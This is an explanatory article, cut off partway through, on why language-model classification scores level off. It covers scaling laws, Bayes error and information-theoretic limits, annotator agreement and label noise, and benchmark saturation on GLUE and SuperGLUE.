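# Diminishing returns and ceilings in language model classification: whether scaling or adaptation helps

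## What does it mean for classification performance to level off?

Text classification means assigning a text one label, or sometimes several, from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, one to five stars, or several dozen reasons for writing to a bank. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large bodies of text, now do much of this work. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling them, which means adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training text and computation. On many classification tasks, scaling shows diminishing returns, with each increase improving accuracy less than the last. Eventually the scores seem to stop rising, which is called a plateau. A plateau may or may not be at the ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the task's inputs, labels and scoring rule.

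*Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a dataset of 13,083 customer messages to a bank, each with one of 77 labels for what the customer wants. Some labels are close in meaning. A message asking why a top-up won't go through belongs under "failed top-up", while one about a top-up that seemed complete before the money vanished belongs under "reverted top-up". Accuracy is the share of messages for which the model returns the dataset's label, and error is the remaining share. Where some labels are much rarer than others, researchers often report F1 instead. For each label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the messages the model gave that label, the share that belong there) and recall (of the messages that belong there, the share the model gave that label). Macro F1 averages these scores over the labels,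 so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

### Three ways to get a label from a language model

In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task in words without changing the model's weights. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) used prompts that described the model's role, listed all the labels, specified the form of the answer and included the message to classify. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct label after minor clean-up of capitals, articles and punctuation. The 41 open models they tested, with 135 million to 9 billion parameters, averaged 39% on BANKING77, and none passed 80%.

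Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt, again without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing to train the model on labelled examples of the task. Casanueva and colleagues put a new output layer on BERT-Large, an encoder model (one that takes in the whole text at once) with 340 million parameters, and trained the whole network on BANKING77. It reached 83.4% accuracy with ten training messages per label, 90.0% with thirty and 93.7% with the full training set. (They call the first two settings "few-shot", meaning training on few examples, not prompting with them.) For the last result, BERT-Large had trained on thousands of messages with this dataset's own labels. It is smaller than most of the prompted models, so size cannot explain the gap between 39% and 94%.

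### Scale and the power law

Before any of this comes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The pre-training loss measures how little probability the model gave, on average, to the token that actually came next. As models grow, this loss falls along a curve that researchers describe with a power law and a floor:

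error = floor + k × N^(−a)

N is the size of the model, k sets the height of the curve, a sets its steepness, and the excess is the part above the floor. Every time N grows by the same factor, the excess shrinks by the same factor, so each equal absolute gain takes a larger increase in N than the last. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) measured such curves against the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the excess takes about seven times the data at an exponent of 0.35 and about 20,000 times at 0.07.

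The best-known version, from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, has separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D: loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss of an ideal model of the text, the N term reflects the limits of a finite network, and the D term reflects finite training. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the work. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and refitted the curve, obtaining

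loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With twenty training tokens per parameter, this gives a loss of about 2.53 at one billion parameters, 2.13 at ten billion, 1.96 at a hundred billion and 1.88 at a trillion. Each tenfold increase in parameters takes roughly a hundred times the computation, and the loss falls by 0.40, then 0.18, then 0.08.

Loss has a floor because several continuations of a text are usually possible, so no model can predict it perfectly. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their curves but reasoned that it had to come, since this uncertainty gives language non-zero entropy. It was long unclear why loss should approach the floor as a power law. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation for the data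 term. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, as distance^(−β) (not the β of the Chinchilla law). A model can exploit a correlation only once it stands out from sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the amount of text P, so the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls with usable distance n as n^(−γ), so the excess loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). Small models that they trained from scratch on two text collections closely followed the predicted slope. The derivation does not extend to model size.

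The fitted floor is less certain than its decimal places suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues had put it at 1.69, partly because their fitting program stopped too early. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run, the alternatives' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The refit above used runs of up to about 16 billion parameters, so its figures for a hundred billion and a trillion are the same kind of extrapolation.

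A fitted error floor may also come from the model rather than the task. Hestness and colleagues trained speech recognisers of several fixed sizes on increasing amounts of audio. The model with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours and the one with 6 million at around 860, while larger models kept improving.

Pre-training loss and classification error have different floors. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models to generate images and then fine-tuned them to classify photographs. Classification error kept falling smoothly with model size even where the generative loss had begun to flatten. The same formula can describe a classifier's error, but with different values for the floor, k and a.

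### Accuracy flattens even under steady progress

Suppose that each increase in a model's size halves its excess error, which is the error above the lowest rate any model could reach. The table shows two tasks on which the model starts at 80% accuracy. The lowest possible error rate is zero on one task and 8% on the other.

| Enlargements | Accuracy, no floor | Log-odds, no floor | Accuracy, 8% floor | Log-odds, 8% floor |
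|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 1 | 90% | 2.20 | 86% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 95% | 2.94 | 89% | 2.09 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 3.66 | 90.5% | 2.25 |

Without a floor, the error rate halves at each step, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, so accuracy rises by 10, 5 and then 2.5 points. With the floor, accuracy rises by 6, 3 and then 1.5 points. Both accuracy curves flatten in much the same way, and a reader could take either for a model nearing its limit. The relative drop in error distinguishes them, because it stays at 50% without a floor but shrinks from 30% to 21% to 14% with one.

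Log-odds also separate accuracies that are crowded near one. The log-odds of an accuracy p are log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used this measure to choose among image crops when a network's probabilities were all close to one.

The right scale depends on the use. If bank staff must redirect every misrouted message by hand, error is the natural unit, because going from 95% to 97.5% accuracy halves their work. Log-odds suit comparisons over a wide range because they treat both ends alike. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 80% to 90%, although the first cuts error by only a ninth and the second halves it. Near 100%, however, log-odds become too sensitive to single mistakes. On a test of 500 messages, a drop from two mistakes to one moves the log-odds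 by 0.7, almost as much as a drop from twenty to ten, and with no mistakes they are infinite.

### Four causes of a plateau

The least worrying cause of a plateau is that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. Plotting error or log-odds instead removes the plateau.

An error floor set by the labels or the inputs remains however good the model is. Suppose one in ten BANKING77 messages fits two labels equally well and the rest are clear. The best possible classifier still gets half of the doubtful messages wrong, so its error, the Bayes error, is 5% and the ceiling is 95%. Real datasets also contain label noise, meaning mistakes in the labels. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, ran two automated checks and flagged over 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages, 14%, as possibly mislabelled. Removing these messages raised their classifier's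 F1 by 4.5%. Automated checks flag too many examples, though. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had crowd workers check similar flags in ten common datasets, and the workers confirmed 51% of them. Even so, the researchers estimate that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong on average, so a model that was always right would lose those points.

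Sometimes the input doesn't contain the answer. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a language model predicted sports fans' survey ratings from their written comments and matched the exact rating 39% of the time. The same predictions identified 94 to 96% of the fans who reported a bad experience. How well a text can be classified therefore depends on the question, and coarser labels can have a much higher ceiling. A better prompt moved part of the limit, so the 39% is one setup's score rather than a measured ceiling.

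A third kind of plateau comes from a poor fit between pre-training and the task. Casanueva and colleagues also froze BERT-Large's weights and trained only a small classifier on its outputs, which reached 87.2% on BANKING77. Two smaller encoders trained to pick the right reply in conversations, combined and frozen in the same way, reached 93.4%. With ten messages per label the gap was wider, 67.6% against 85.2%. The messages evidently held enough information for 93%, but general pre-training had left it in a form that a small classifier could not easily use. Fine-tuning BERT closed the gap.

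Finally, the test may be too coarse to detect real gains. Ganesh and colleagues compared their five best models on 500 commands to a voice assistant and found no statistically significant difference between any two. At 80% accuracy, 500 items leave a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Tests can also be too easy. On SNIPS, a dataset with seven labels, 32 of the 41 models passed 80%, and one of them scored 91% despite averaging 21% across the suite. Changing the scoring scale does not make an easy test more informative. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated an exam on which a quarter of the candidates answered everything correctly, and scored it on a bounded and an unbounded scale. The two scales were equally poor at distinguishing the top candidates, because those candidates had all given the same answers.

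These causes can look the same from the scores alone. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "saturation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, and "stagnation" for cases where they are indistinguishable but not close to it. Stagnation may reflect weak models, noise or an insensitive test. On Ganesh and colleagues' hardest dataset, messages to a fantasy cricket service, the best model reached 53.7%, and that score doesn't show whether the problem lies in the labels, the messages or the models. The pattern of mistakes can be more informative. On the voice-assistant commands, 21 of the 41 models had the same most frequent error, confusing requests to play music with questions about music, which points to the label list more than to any one model.

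### What each remedy can change

The usual remedies are larger models, fine-tuning, domain adaptation (further pre-training on unlabelled text from the field) and additional kinds of input, and they act on different parts of the error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input removes. A model's answer depends on the input alone, so it cannot carry more information about the correct label than the input does, whatever the model's size or design. This ceiling can differ from the highest possible accuracy. In the example with one doubtful message in ten, and with 77 equally common labels, it would be 98%, while the accuracy ceiling would be 95%.

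Scaling and fine-tuning reduce the error above the floor but don't lower the floor itself. Fine-tuning helps most when a dataset's labels follow conventions that a general model can't guess. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, a concept models can learn from general text, but that fine-tuning kept an advantage where the labels followed special guidelines.

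New information about the individual case can raise the ceiling. With a record of the customer's transactions, a classifier could often tell a failed top-up from a reverted one when the message doesn't make clear which one happened. If the record resolved half of these unclear messages, the ceiling would rise from 95% to 97.5%. Majumdar proves that the gain cannot exceed the part of the uncertainty that obtainable facts would resolve, and that it is zero if the extra input adds no information about the label beyond the text. A photograph or recording that only repeats the message would therefore not raise the ceiling.

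Majumdar also counts few-shot examples among the additions that raise the ceiling. That seems too generous for a single task with a fixed list of labels. The labelling rules are the same for every message, so the best possible classifier already takes them into account, and examples of the rules only bring an actual model closer to it. The transaction record can raise the ceiling because it varies from message to message.

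When annotators disagree over a matter of judgement that no missing fact would settle, neither scaling nor extra input helps. In these cases, Majumdar advises redefining the task so that a person still handles the subjective part.

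## What is the best accuracy any model could reach?

The ceiling on accuracy depends on how firmly each input settles its own label. Write p(y|x) for the probability that input x has label y. The best possible classifier always gives the most probable label, so on that input it errs with probability 1 − max p(y|x). The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

Bayes error = average over x of [1 − max p(y|x)]

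A task might have three items and two possible labels. The label probabilities are 1 and 0 for the first item, 0.7 and 0.3 for the second, and 0.55 and 0.45 for the third. The best possible classifier is wrong on these items 0%, 30% and 45% of the time, an average of 25%, so the ceiling is 75%. A model that scores 74% on this task can gain only one more percentage point, even if it reaches 95% on other tasks.

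These probabilities depend on who does the labelling. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, defines p(y|x) as the chance that a random annotator from a given pool would choose label y, under particular guidelines and with a particular view of the input and list of labels. If any of these changes, the ceiling changes too. For example, a model that reads a whole conversation may beat a ceiling calculated for single messages, even if that ceiling was calculated correctly. The Bayes error also doesn't measure how hard the ceiling is to reach. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that a classifier with a limited number of training examples may be very unlikely to reach it.

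F1 has no such simple ceiling, because it is calculated from all the predictions for a label together rather than averaged over items. Inoshita calculated a reference value by choosing the best cut-off on estimated label probabilities. This gave an F1 pooled over all labels of 0.407, but an ordinary public classifier scored 0.438.

### Limits from information theory

Uncertainty gives a second way to describe the limit. The entropy H(Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the input. A fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the input. The difference between the two is the mutual information I(X;Y), which is how much the input reveals about the label. Fano's inequality links the remaining uncertainty to the error rate e of any classifier that chooses among K labels:

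H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If the inputs leave a lot of uncertainty about the labels, e cannot be small.

The bound never exceeds the true minimum error, but it can be well below it. The three items above leave an average of 0.62 bits of uncertainty, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 16%, while the true minimum is 25%. Applying the inequality to each item and then averaging, as Inoshita does, gives exactly 25% when there are two labels. With more labels, a gap can remain. If an item has three possible labels and two of them are equally likely, the best classifier errs half the time, but the inequality gives a lower bound of only 23%.

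A model's answer Ŷ cannot carry more information about the label than its input X does. The formal version of this limit is the data processing inequality:

I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A model that reasons at length before choosing a label has the same limit unless it looks up new information, because its reasoning is otherwise also a function of the input. Majumdar divides I(X;Y) by H(Y) to get the reliability ceiling.

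This ratio can be much lower than the accuracy ceiling because it measures what the input contributes, while accuracy also includes what a model could get by guessing the common label. If all three items lean towards the same label, a model that ignored the input and always gave that label would reach the accuracy ceiling of 75%, but the reliability ceiling is 23%. If the second item leans the other way, the reliability ceiling is 35% and the accuracy ceiling is still 75%.

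Majumdar splits the gap between the reliability ceiling and one into two parts:

1 − I(X;Y)/H(Y) = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable part, δ_r, comes from facts missing from the input, and the subjective part, δ_u, comes from matters of judgement with no fixed answer. Both parts are zero in arithmetic. Medical diagnosis has only the resolvable part, since further tests can in principle settle the question. Creative writing has a subjective part that more input cannot remove.

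As evidence, Majumdar notes that on mathematics benchmarks where the leading models score about the same, their scores are almost perfect, while on most writing benchmarks they bunch together well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but weak models or an insensitive test could also cause bunching at a low score. The split also has no separate term for annotators' mistakes, such as clicking the wrong label, which add uncertainty that is neither a missing fact nor a matter of judgement.

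### Agreement between annotators is not an upper bound

Researchers rarely know the label probabilities, so many have used the agreement between human annotators to estimate the ceiling. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. On the Albanian and Spanish tweets, for example, the classifier was barely better than chance but came very close to the annotators' agreement.

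A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Suppose annotators give an item one label with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Two annotators agree when both choose the first label (0.49) or both choose the second (0.09), so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always gives the first label matches a random annotator 70% of the time, because only the annotator's label varies. In general, two annotators from the same pool agree with probability Σp², which is never larger than the probability of the most common label.

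| Label probabilities | Two annotators agree | Best match with one annotator | Best match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 58% | 70% | 78.4% |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 50.5% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Average | 69.5% | 75% | 78.6% |

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) ran a large set of simulations and found that a model's performance can exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy and apply different rules.

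A model can also exceed the level of agreement between raters by learning one group's labelling habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) covers classifying recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had put agreement between raters at up to 88%, but this limit did not apply to the TUAB dataset, because a single team had labelled it and a model could learn to reproduce that team's judgement.

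The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule, as the last column of the table shows. On the 0.7/0.3 item, the best model matches the majority of three annotators 78.4% of the time and the majority of five 83.7%. With enough voters the figure approaches 100%, although people disagree about the item as much as before. Inoshita therefore distinguishes three scoring rules: a match with one random annotator, a match with the majority, and the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators'. A ceiling calculated for one rule does not apply to scores under another.

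### Mistakes, real disagreement and too few votes

When annotators split 70/30 on a text, the text may be open to two readings (human label variation), or it may be clear and 30% of annotators got it wrong (label noise). Either way, no model can match a random annotator's label more than 70% of the time, but with label noise, a model at that limit could be right every time. Two annotators agree 58% of the time in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't show which one applies. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes annotators' observable agreement from their unobservable accuracy against a true label. On a two-label task, annotators who are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of items.

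Having the same person label the same item twice can help explain why annotators disagree. In the Twitter study, people agreed with themselves more often than with each other on every dataset except one, where many of the Spanish annotations were of low quality. Random mistakes would lower both kinds of agreement equally, so the gap suggests lasting differences in how people read the tweets.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the number of annotators. If three people label the 0.7/0.3 item, they all choose the same label 37% of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average majority share is 0.37 × 100% + 0.63 × 67% = 79%. Using this share as the ceiling would overstate the true value of 70% by nine points. With five people, the average share is still 75%. Even an item on which people are evenly divided has an average majority share of 75% with three annotators.

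Having too few votes hides disagreement, which makes the estimated ceiling too high and the model look further from it than it is. Treating labeling mistakes as real disagreement makes the estimate too low, so an ordinary model may seem to have reached the ceiling.

### Methods for estimating the Bayes error

When many people have labelled each item, researchers can put the vote shares into the formula. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) did this for tasks with two labels in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* If the first label has probability c, the best classifier errs on that item with probability min(c, 1 − c), and the average of these values estimates the Bayes error. The method doesn't require a trained model or the inputs. With exact probabilities for 10,000 items, the estimate is within 0.7 percentage points of the true Bayes error at least 95% of the time.

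Vote shares are not exact, however, and taking the smaller share turns random error into bias, as in the three-voter example. Ishida and colleagues remove the bias when they also know which label is truly more likely for each item. They then always use the share of the other label, even when it exceeds one half. On the 0.7/0.3 item, that share averages exactly 30% over repeated draws of three people.

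Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that the bias shrinks as the number of votes per item grows, and faster when the two classes are well separated. They also warn that calibrated probabilities alone don't guarantee an accurate estimate. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the items rated 0.7 have the label. If half the items in a set clearly have the label and the other half clearly don't, a rater who gives every item 0.5 is calibrated, but the formula would return a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. Isotonic calibration, which converts ratings to probabilities while keeping their order, does lead to the right answer as the data grow, under a weaker assumption than the earlier method needed.

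An estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error any model could reach, is comparable with a model's error only if the labels behind both come from the same procedure. Ishida and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes, shows the problem. A later project had collected about 50 human labels for each test image, and the researchers used these to estimate the Bayes error. They grouped the ten classes into two in four different ways, and each time a Vision Transformer, a strong image model, had a lower error than the estimated minimum. This was still true when they removed test images that duplicated training images and when they used a fresh test set. The likely reason is that the original labels came from search terms, which labellers then checked, while the later annotators saw only the shrunken images and were less sure. When the researchers scored the model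 on labels drawn from the later annotators, its error was equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

Other methods do not need multiple labels. In *Learning to Benchmark*, Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019) count how many of each item's neighbours belong to each class, and use the ratio of the counts to estimate the ratio of the class probabilities. Their estimate improves quickly with more data if the probabilities vary smoothly enough. But neighbours become scarce as the number of features grows. According to Theisen and colleagues, most estimators of this kind need about (1/ε)^d items for neighbourhoods of radius ε and d features. With a radius of one half and 100 features, that is more than 10^30 items, and neural networks often represent a text with several hundred features.

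Theisen and colleagues instead generate images whose Bayes error they know. They train a normalizing flow, a model that turns random numbers into images through a reversible transformation. The random numbers for each class come from a separate bell-shaped distribution, and the researchers can calculate the Bayes error of these numbers. The images have the same Bayes error because a reversible transformation loses no information about the class. Widening the distributions makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error.

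The researchers trained standard image classifiers on 60,000 images from such models. The classifiers came close to the known optimum on easy versions of the data but fell further short as the data got harder. On synthetic clothing images modelled on the Fashion-MNIST dataset, newer network designs did much better than older ones, but even the best was still substantially below the optimum. The best available model can therefore be well below the ceiling even when its training data come from the same source as the test data.

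The method is less reliable for real datasets. On six of the eleven that Theisen and colleagues examined, the best published error was lower than their estimate of the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, the best published error was 0.3% and the estimate was 2.5%. The estimate is for the images that the flow generates, and the researchers have no direct way to measure how close it is to the Bayes error for real images. They also knew of no significant work on fitting such models accurately to text.

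Estimates of the Bayes error for Fashion-MNIST conflict. Theisen and colleagues estimate 3.4% for its ten classes, and Ishida and colleagues estimate 3.5% after merging the classes into two groups. Merging classes cannot raise the Bayes error, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same labels. Much of the difference is probably because Ishida and colleagues collected new labels from people looking at small grey images.

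### Emotion labels: estimating a ceiling from three votes

Few text datasets have 50 labels per item. GoEmotions, a set of 57,828 texts with 27 emotion labels plus "neutral", has an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita designed a method for datasets with few labels per item and reported a range for the ceiling instead of a single value. The main results use seven broader groups of emotions and measure how often a prediction matches the label from one randomly chosen annotator.

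The first step estimates the lowest possible error in three ways. Raw vote shares give the lowest estimate, 25.8%, for the reason in the three-voter example. NSB, a statistical method designed for small samples, gives the highest, 39.1%. The third method learns from all the texts which patterns of votes are common, such as near-unanimity or a split between two particular emotions, and uses them to interpret the few votes on each text. It gives 37.9%. A representative public classifier had an error of 38.8%, which is 13 points from the ceiling by the lowest estimate and within a point of it by the other two.

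The second step divides each text's annotators into two groups. One group's labels determine the ceiling and the other's score the classifier, so that the same accidental votes don't affect both numbers. This leaves only 2.3 annotators per text for estimating the ceiling, which pushes the low end down further.

The third step tries to remove annotation noise. Inoshita assumes that each annotator sometimes gives a label unrelated to the text, and estimates how often each one does this by comparing their answers with other people's answers to the same texts. This lowers the bottom of the range again. Finally, Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds at the most cautious end of every estimate.

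Estimates of the irreducible share of the classifier's error range from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator. A share above 100% is impossible, so Inoshita treats it as a sign of a problem with the ceiling estimate or the data, not as evidence of superhuman performance. Varying the settings lowers the bottom of the range to 34%. The only claim that passes every check is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible.

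That figure is deliberately conservative. Inoshita tested the method on simulated data where the true minimum error was 26.1% and each text had three annotators. Raw vote shares were 7.2 points too low and NSB was 6.4 points too high, but the range between them contained the true value in all 100 trials. The middle estimate was off by 0.1 points on average, though the simulated data came from the same family of distributions that the estimate assumes. In another simulation, with as few annotators as GoEmotions has, the noise step removed too much. It estimated the noise rate at 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%, and the minimum error at 21.6% when it was 37.3%. The true irreducible share on GoEmotions is therefore probably well above a third, and the classifier may already be at its ceiling.

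The average also hides large differences between labels. When Inoshita treats each of the 28 labels as a separate yes-or-no question, the lowest possible error is 0.3% for grief, which is rare, and 21.8% for neutral, which is common and vague.

Removing noise also lowered the minimum error on other tasks, from 20.6% to 13.9% for irony detection and from 17.3% to 13.7% for offensive language detection. Inoshita concludes that much of the raw disagreement was noise. But this model would also treat an annotator with a sincere but unusual sense of irony as noisy, so some of the disagreement it removed may be real variation.

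### One task near human agreement and one far below its ceiling

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, asked models to compare two Chinese government directives and decide whether the later one continues, broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier policy, or concerns something else. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

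Four large prompted models, including GPT-5, scored between 0.26 and 0.28 against expert labels. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on expert labels scored 0.524. Two experts who independently labelled the same pairs scored 0.527 against each other, and the researchers describe the fine-tuned model as reaching the human ceiling.

The match between the two kappas is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. The experts' kappa comes from 119 pairs, so its margin of error is about ±0.15. The labels behind the two kappas also differ. The experts agreed on 75.6% of pairs and the model matched the benchmark's labels on 62.6%, but the kappas are almost equal because the experts put about two thirds of the pairs in one category, which makes their chance agreement much higher. The experts also followed a stricter rule than the one used for the benchmark's labels. Each expert matched the benchmark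 on fewer than half of the pairs when judging whether two directives concern the same policy area at all.

Like any agreement figure, 0.527 is not an upper bound, and a version of the model that gave two separate outputs reached 0.548. There is probably room to improve on the narrower question of whether the directives concern the same policy area, where the fine-tuned model reached 0.431 and the experts reached 0.730 with each other. The strongest sign of a real limit is that the best models' macro F1 was about 2.4 times as high on pairs where the two experts agreed as on pairs where they did not.

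The second task is far from its ceiling. A voice assistant must decide at each pause whether the caller has finished speaking. In *TamilEOT*, Santhoshkumar (2026) built a dataset of 18,485 such pauses from 116 Tamil telephone calls and trained a small audio model to classify them. The model was 86.1% accurate on 30 calls it had not seen. Santhoshkumar estimated that 97.1% of the labels were right, which leaves about 11 points for improvement.

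A listener checked 197 of the clips. Labels that Santhoshkumar derived from simple rules, such as treating a pause in the middle of a transcript segment as unfinished speech, agreed with the listener only 70.1% of the time. Replacing them with labels from a large audio model cost less than $6 and raised agreement to 97.5%. The noise in the original labels was unrelated to the difficulty of the task.

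The 97.1% is a limit from label noise, not an estimate of the Bayes error, because it rests on one listener and measuring ambiguity requires disagreement between listeners. Still, the large audio model received only the recordings, without transcripts, and gave almost the same answers as the listener, so the recordings evidently contain enough information for a score well above 86%. A larger version of the small model's audio encoder also gained 2.9 points, more than the differences of up to 0.9 points between repeated runs of the same set-up. The dataset's size and the model's capacity, rather than the task, explain the 86%.

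### How corrected labels change the scores

Label noise affects some models more than others. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 test photographs from ImageNet, a standard image dataset with 1,000 classes. Annotators could give an image several labels or none. About 38% of the images received more than one label, 4% had no valid label, and another 6% received a single label that contradicted the original. The researchers then compared five multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, with conventional image classifiers.

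| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels | Accuracy where a single new label contradicts the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal) | 37.1% | 47.9% | 24.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (multimodal) | 62.0% | 70.6% | 36.7% |
| InternVL3.5 (multimodal) | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
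| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The multimodal models gained between 6.0 and 10.8 points, while the best conventional classifier, EVA-02, hardly changed. GPT-4o's gap with EVA-02 narrowed from 13.7 points to 7.7. Part of the gain comes from a more generous scoring rule, which accepts any valid label and gives every model credit for images with no valid label. EVA-02 was scored by the same rule but did not benefit, because it had learned from ImageNet's own labels, including their labeling patterns and errors. In the last column, it does worse than every multimodal model except PaliGemma 2.

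A given rate of wrong labels sets a firm ceiling on measured accuracy only for models that cannot predict the errors. A model trained on labels from the same process can learn to repeat the errors, and its score will then overstate how often it is right. Correcting the labels did not move any multimodal model above a conventional classifier, however, and the five multimodal models ranked last among the thirteen models on both sets of labels.

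The new labels are not perfect either. To help the annotators remember all the classes, the labelling tool showed the top 20 model predictions for each image, which may have influenced their choices. In a second round, annotators looked again at images where the new labels and GPT-4o disagreed. For about half of the single-label images, they replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer.

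## How can a study show that a plateau is real?

Most claims of a plateau start from a leaderboard, a public table of scores on a shared test, where the best models score almost the same. The table does not show why the scores have levelled off. Researchers met this problem early with GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English-language tasks.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and their human baselines

GLUE, released in 2018, has nine tasks, nearly all of them classification, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model's overall score is its average over the nine. The best score was 70.0 at launch and 83.9 in May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance at 87.1. Models passed that estimate within weeks, and by early July the top score was 88.4.

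Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, responded with eight harder tasks, leaving out any on which BERT already did too well. They estimated human performance at 89.8, against 71.5 for their best model. Two years later Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, described all eight tasks as effectively saturated. By 2023 the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's, according to Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*

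Nangia and Bowman called their human baseline for GLUE conservative, and it was not a ceiling. They gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on at most 500 test items. Models trained on far more examples. On the task of judging whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, BERT beat the workers by 12.6 points of F1 after training on 364,000 examples, but fell 8 points behind them when trained on only 500. The researchers also had trouble writing instructions that matched that dataset's labels. Across GLUE, people led BERT by 6.6 points on all items and by 10.2 points on the items where all five workers agreed, so BERT had more room to improve than the scores on all items suggested.

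Declerck and colleagues found more problems in SuperGLUE. The best systems beat people on six of its ten tasks (the main eight plus two diagnostic sets), but people had mostly labelled small samples, while the systems were scored on the full tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% comes from 100 of the 3,245 test items. The margin of error on 100 items is about six points, so the top system's 92.4% doesn't prove that it does better than people. Workers on another task earned $3.60 an hour. Some of the labels also look wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, but the dataset's answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

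Bowman and Dahl add that a model can beat people on ambiguous items by learning which label annotators choose most often. Passing a human baseline is therefore weak evidence that a model is near the ceiling.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out and judge a benchmark by how far apart its top models are. Their saturation index takes four steps:

1. Take the five highest scores on the benchmark, from s₁ down to s₅, as shares between 0 and 1.
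2. Estimate the standard error of each score, meaning how much it would typically vary with a different sample of test items. For a test of n items they use SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n^0.5).
3. Divide the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: index = exp(−R²).

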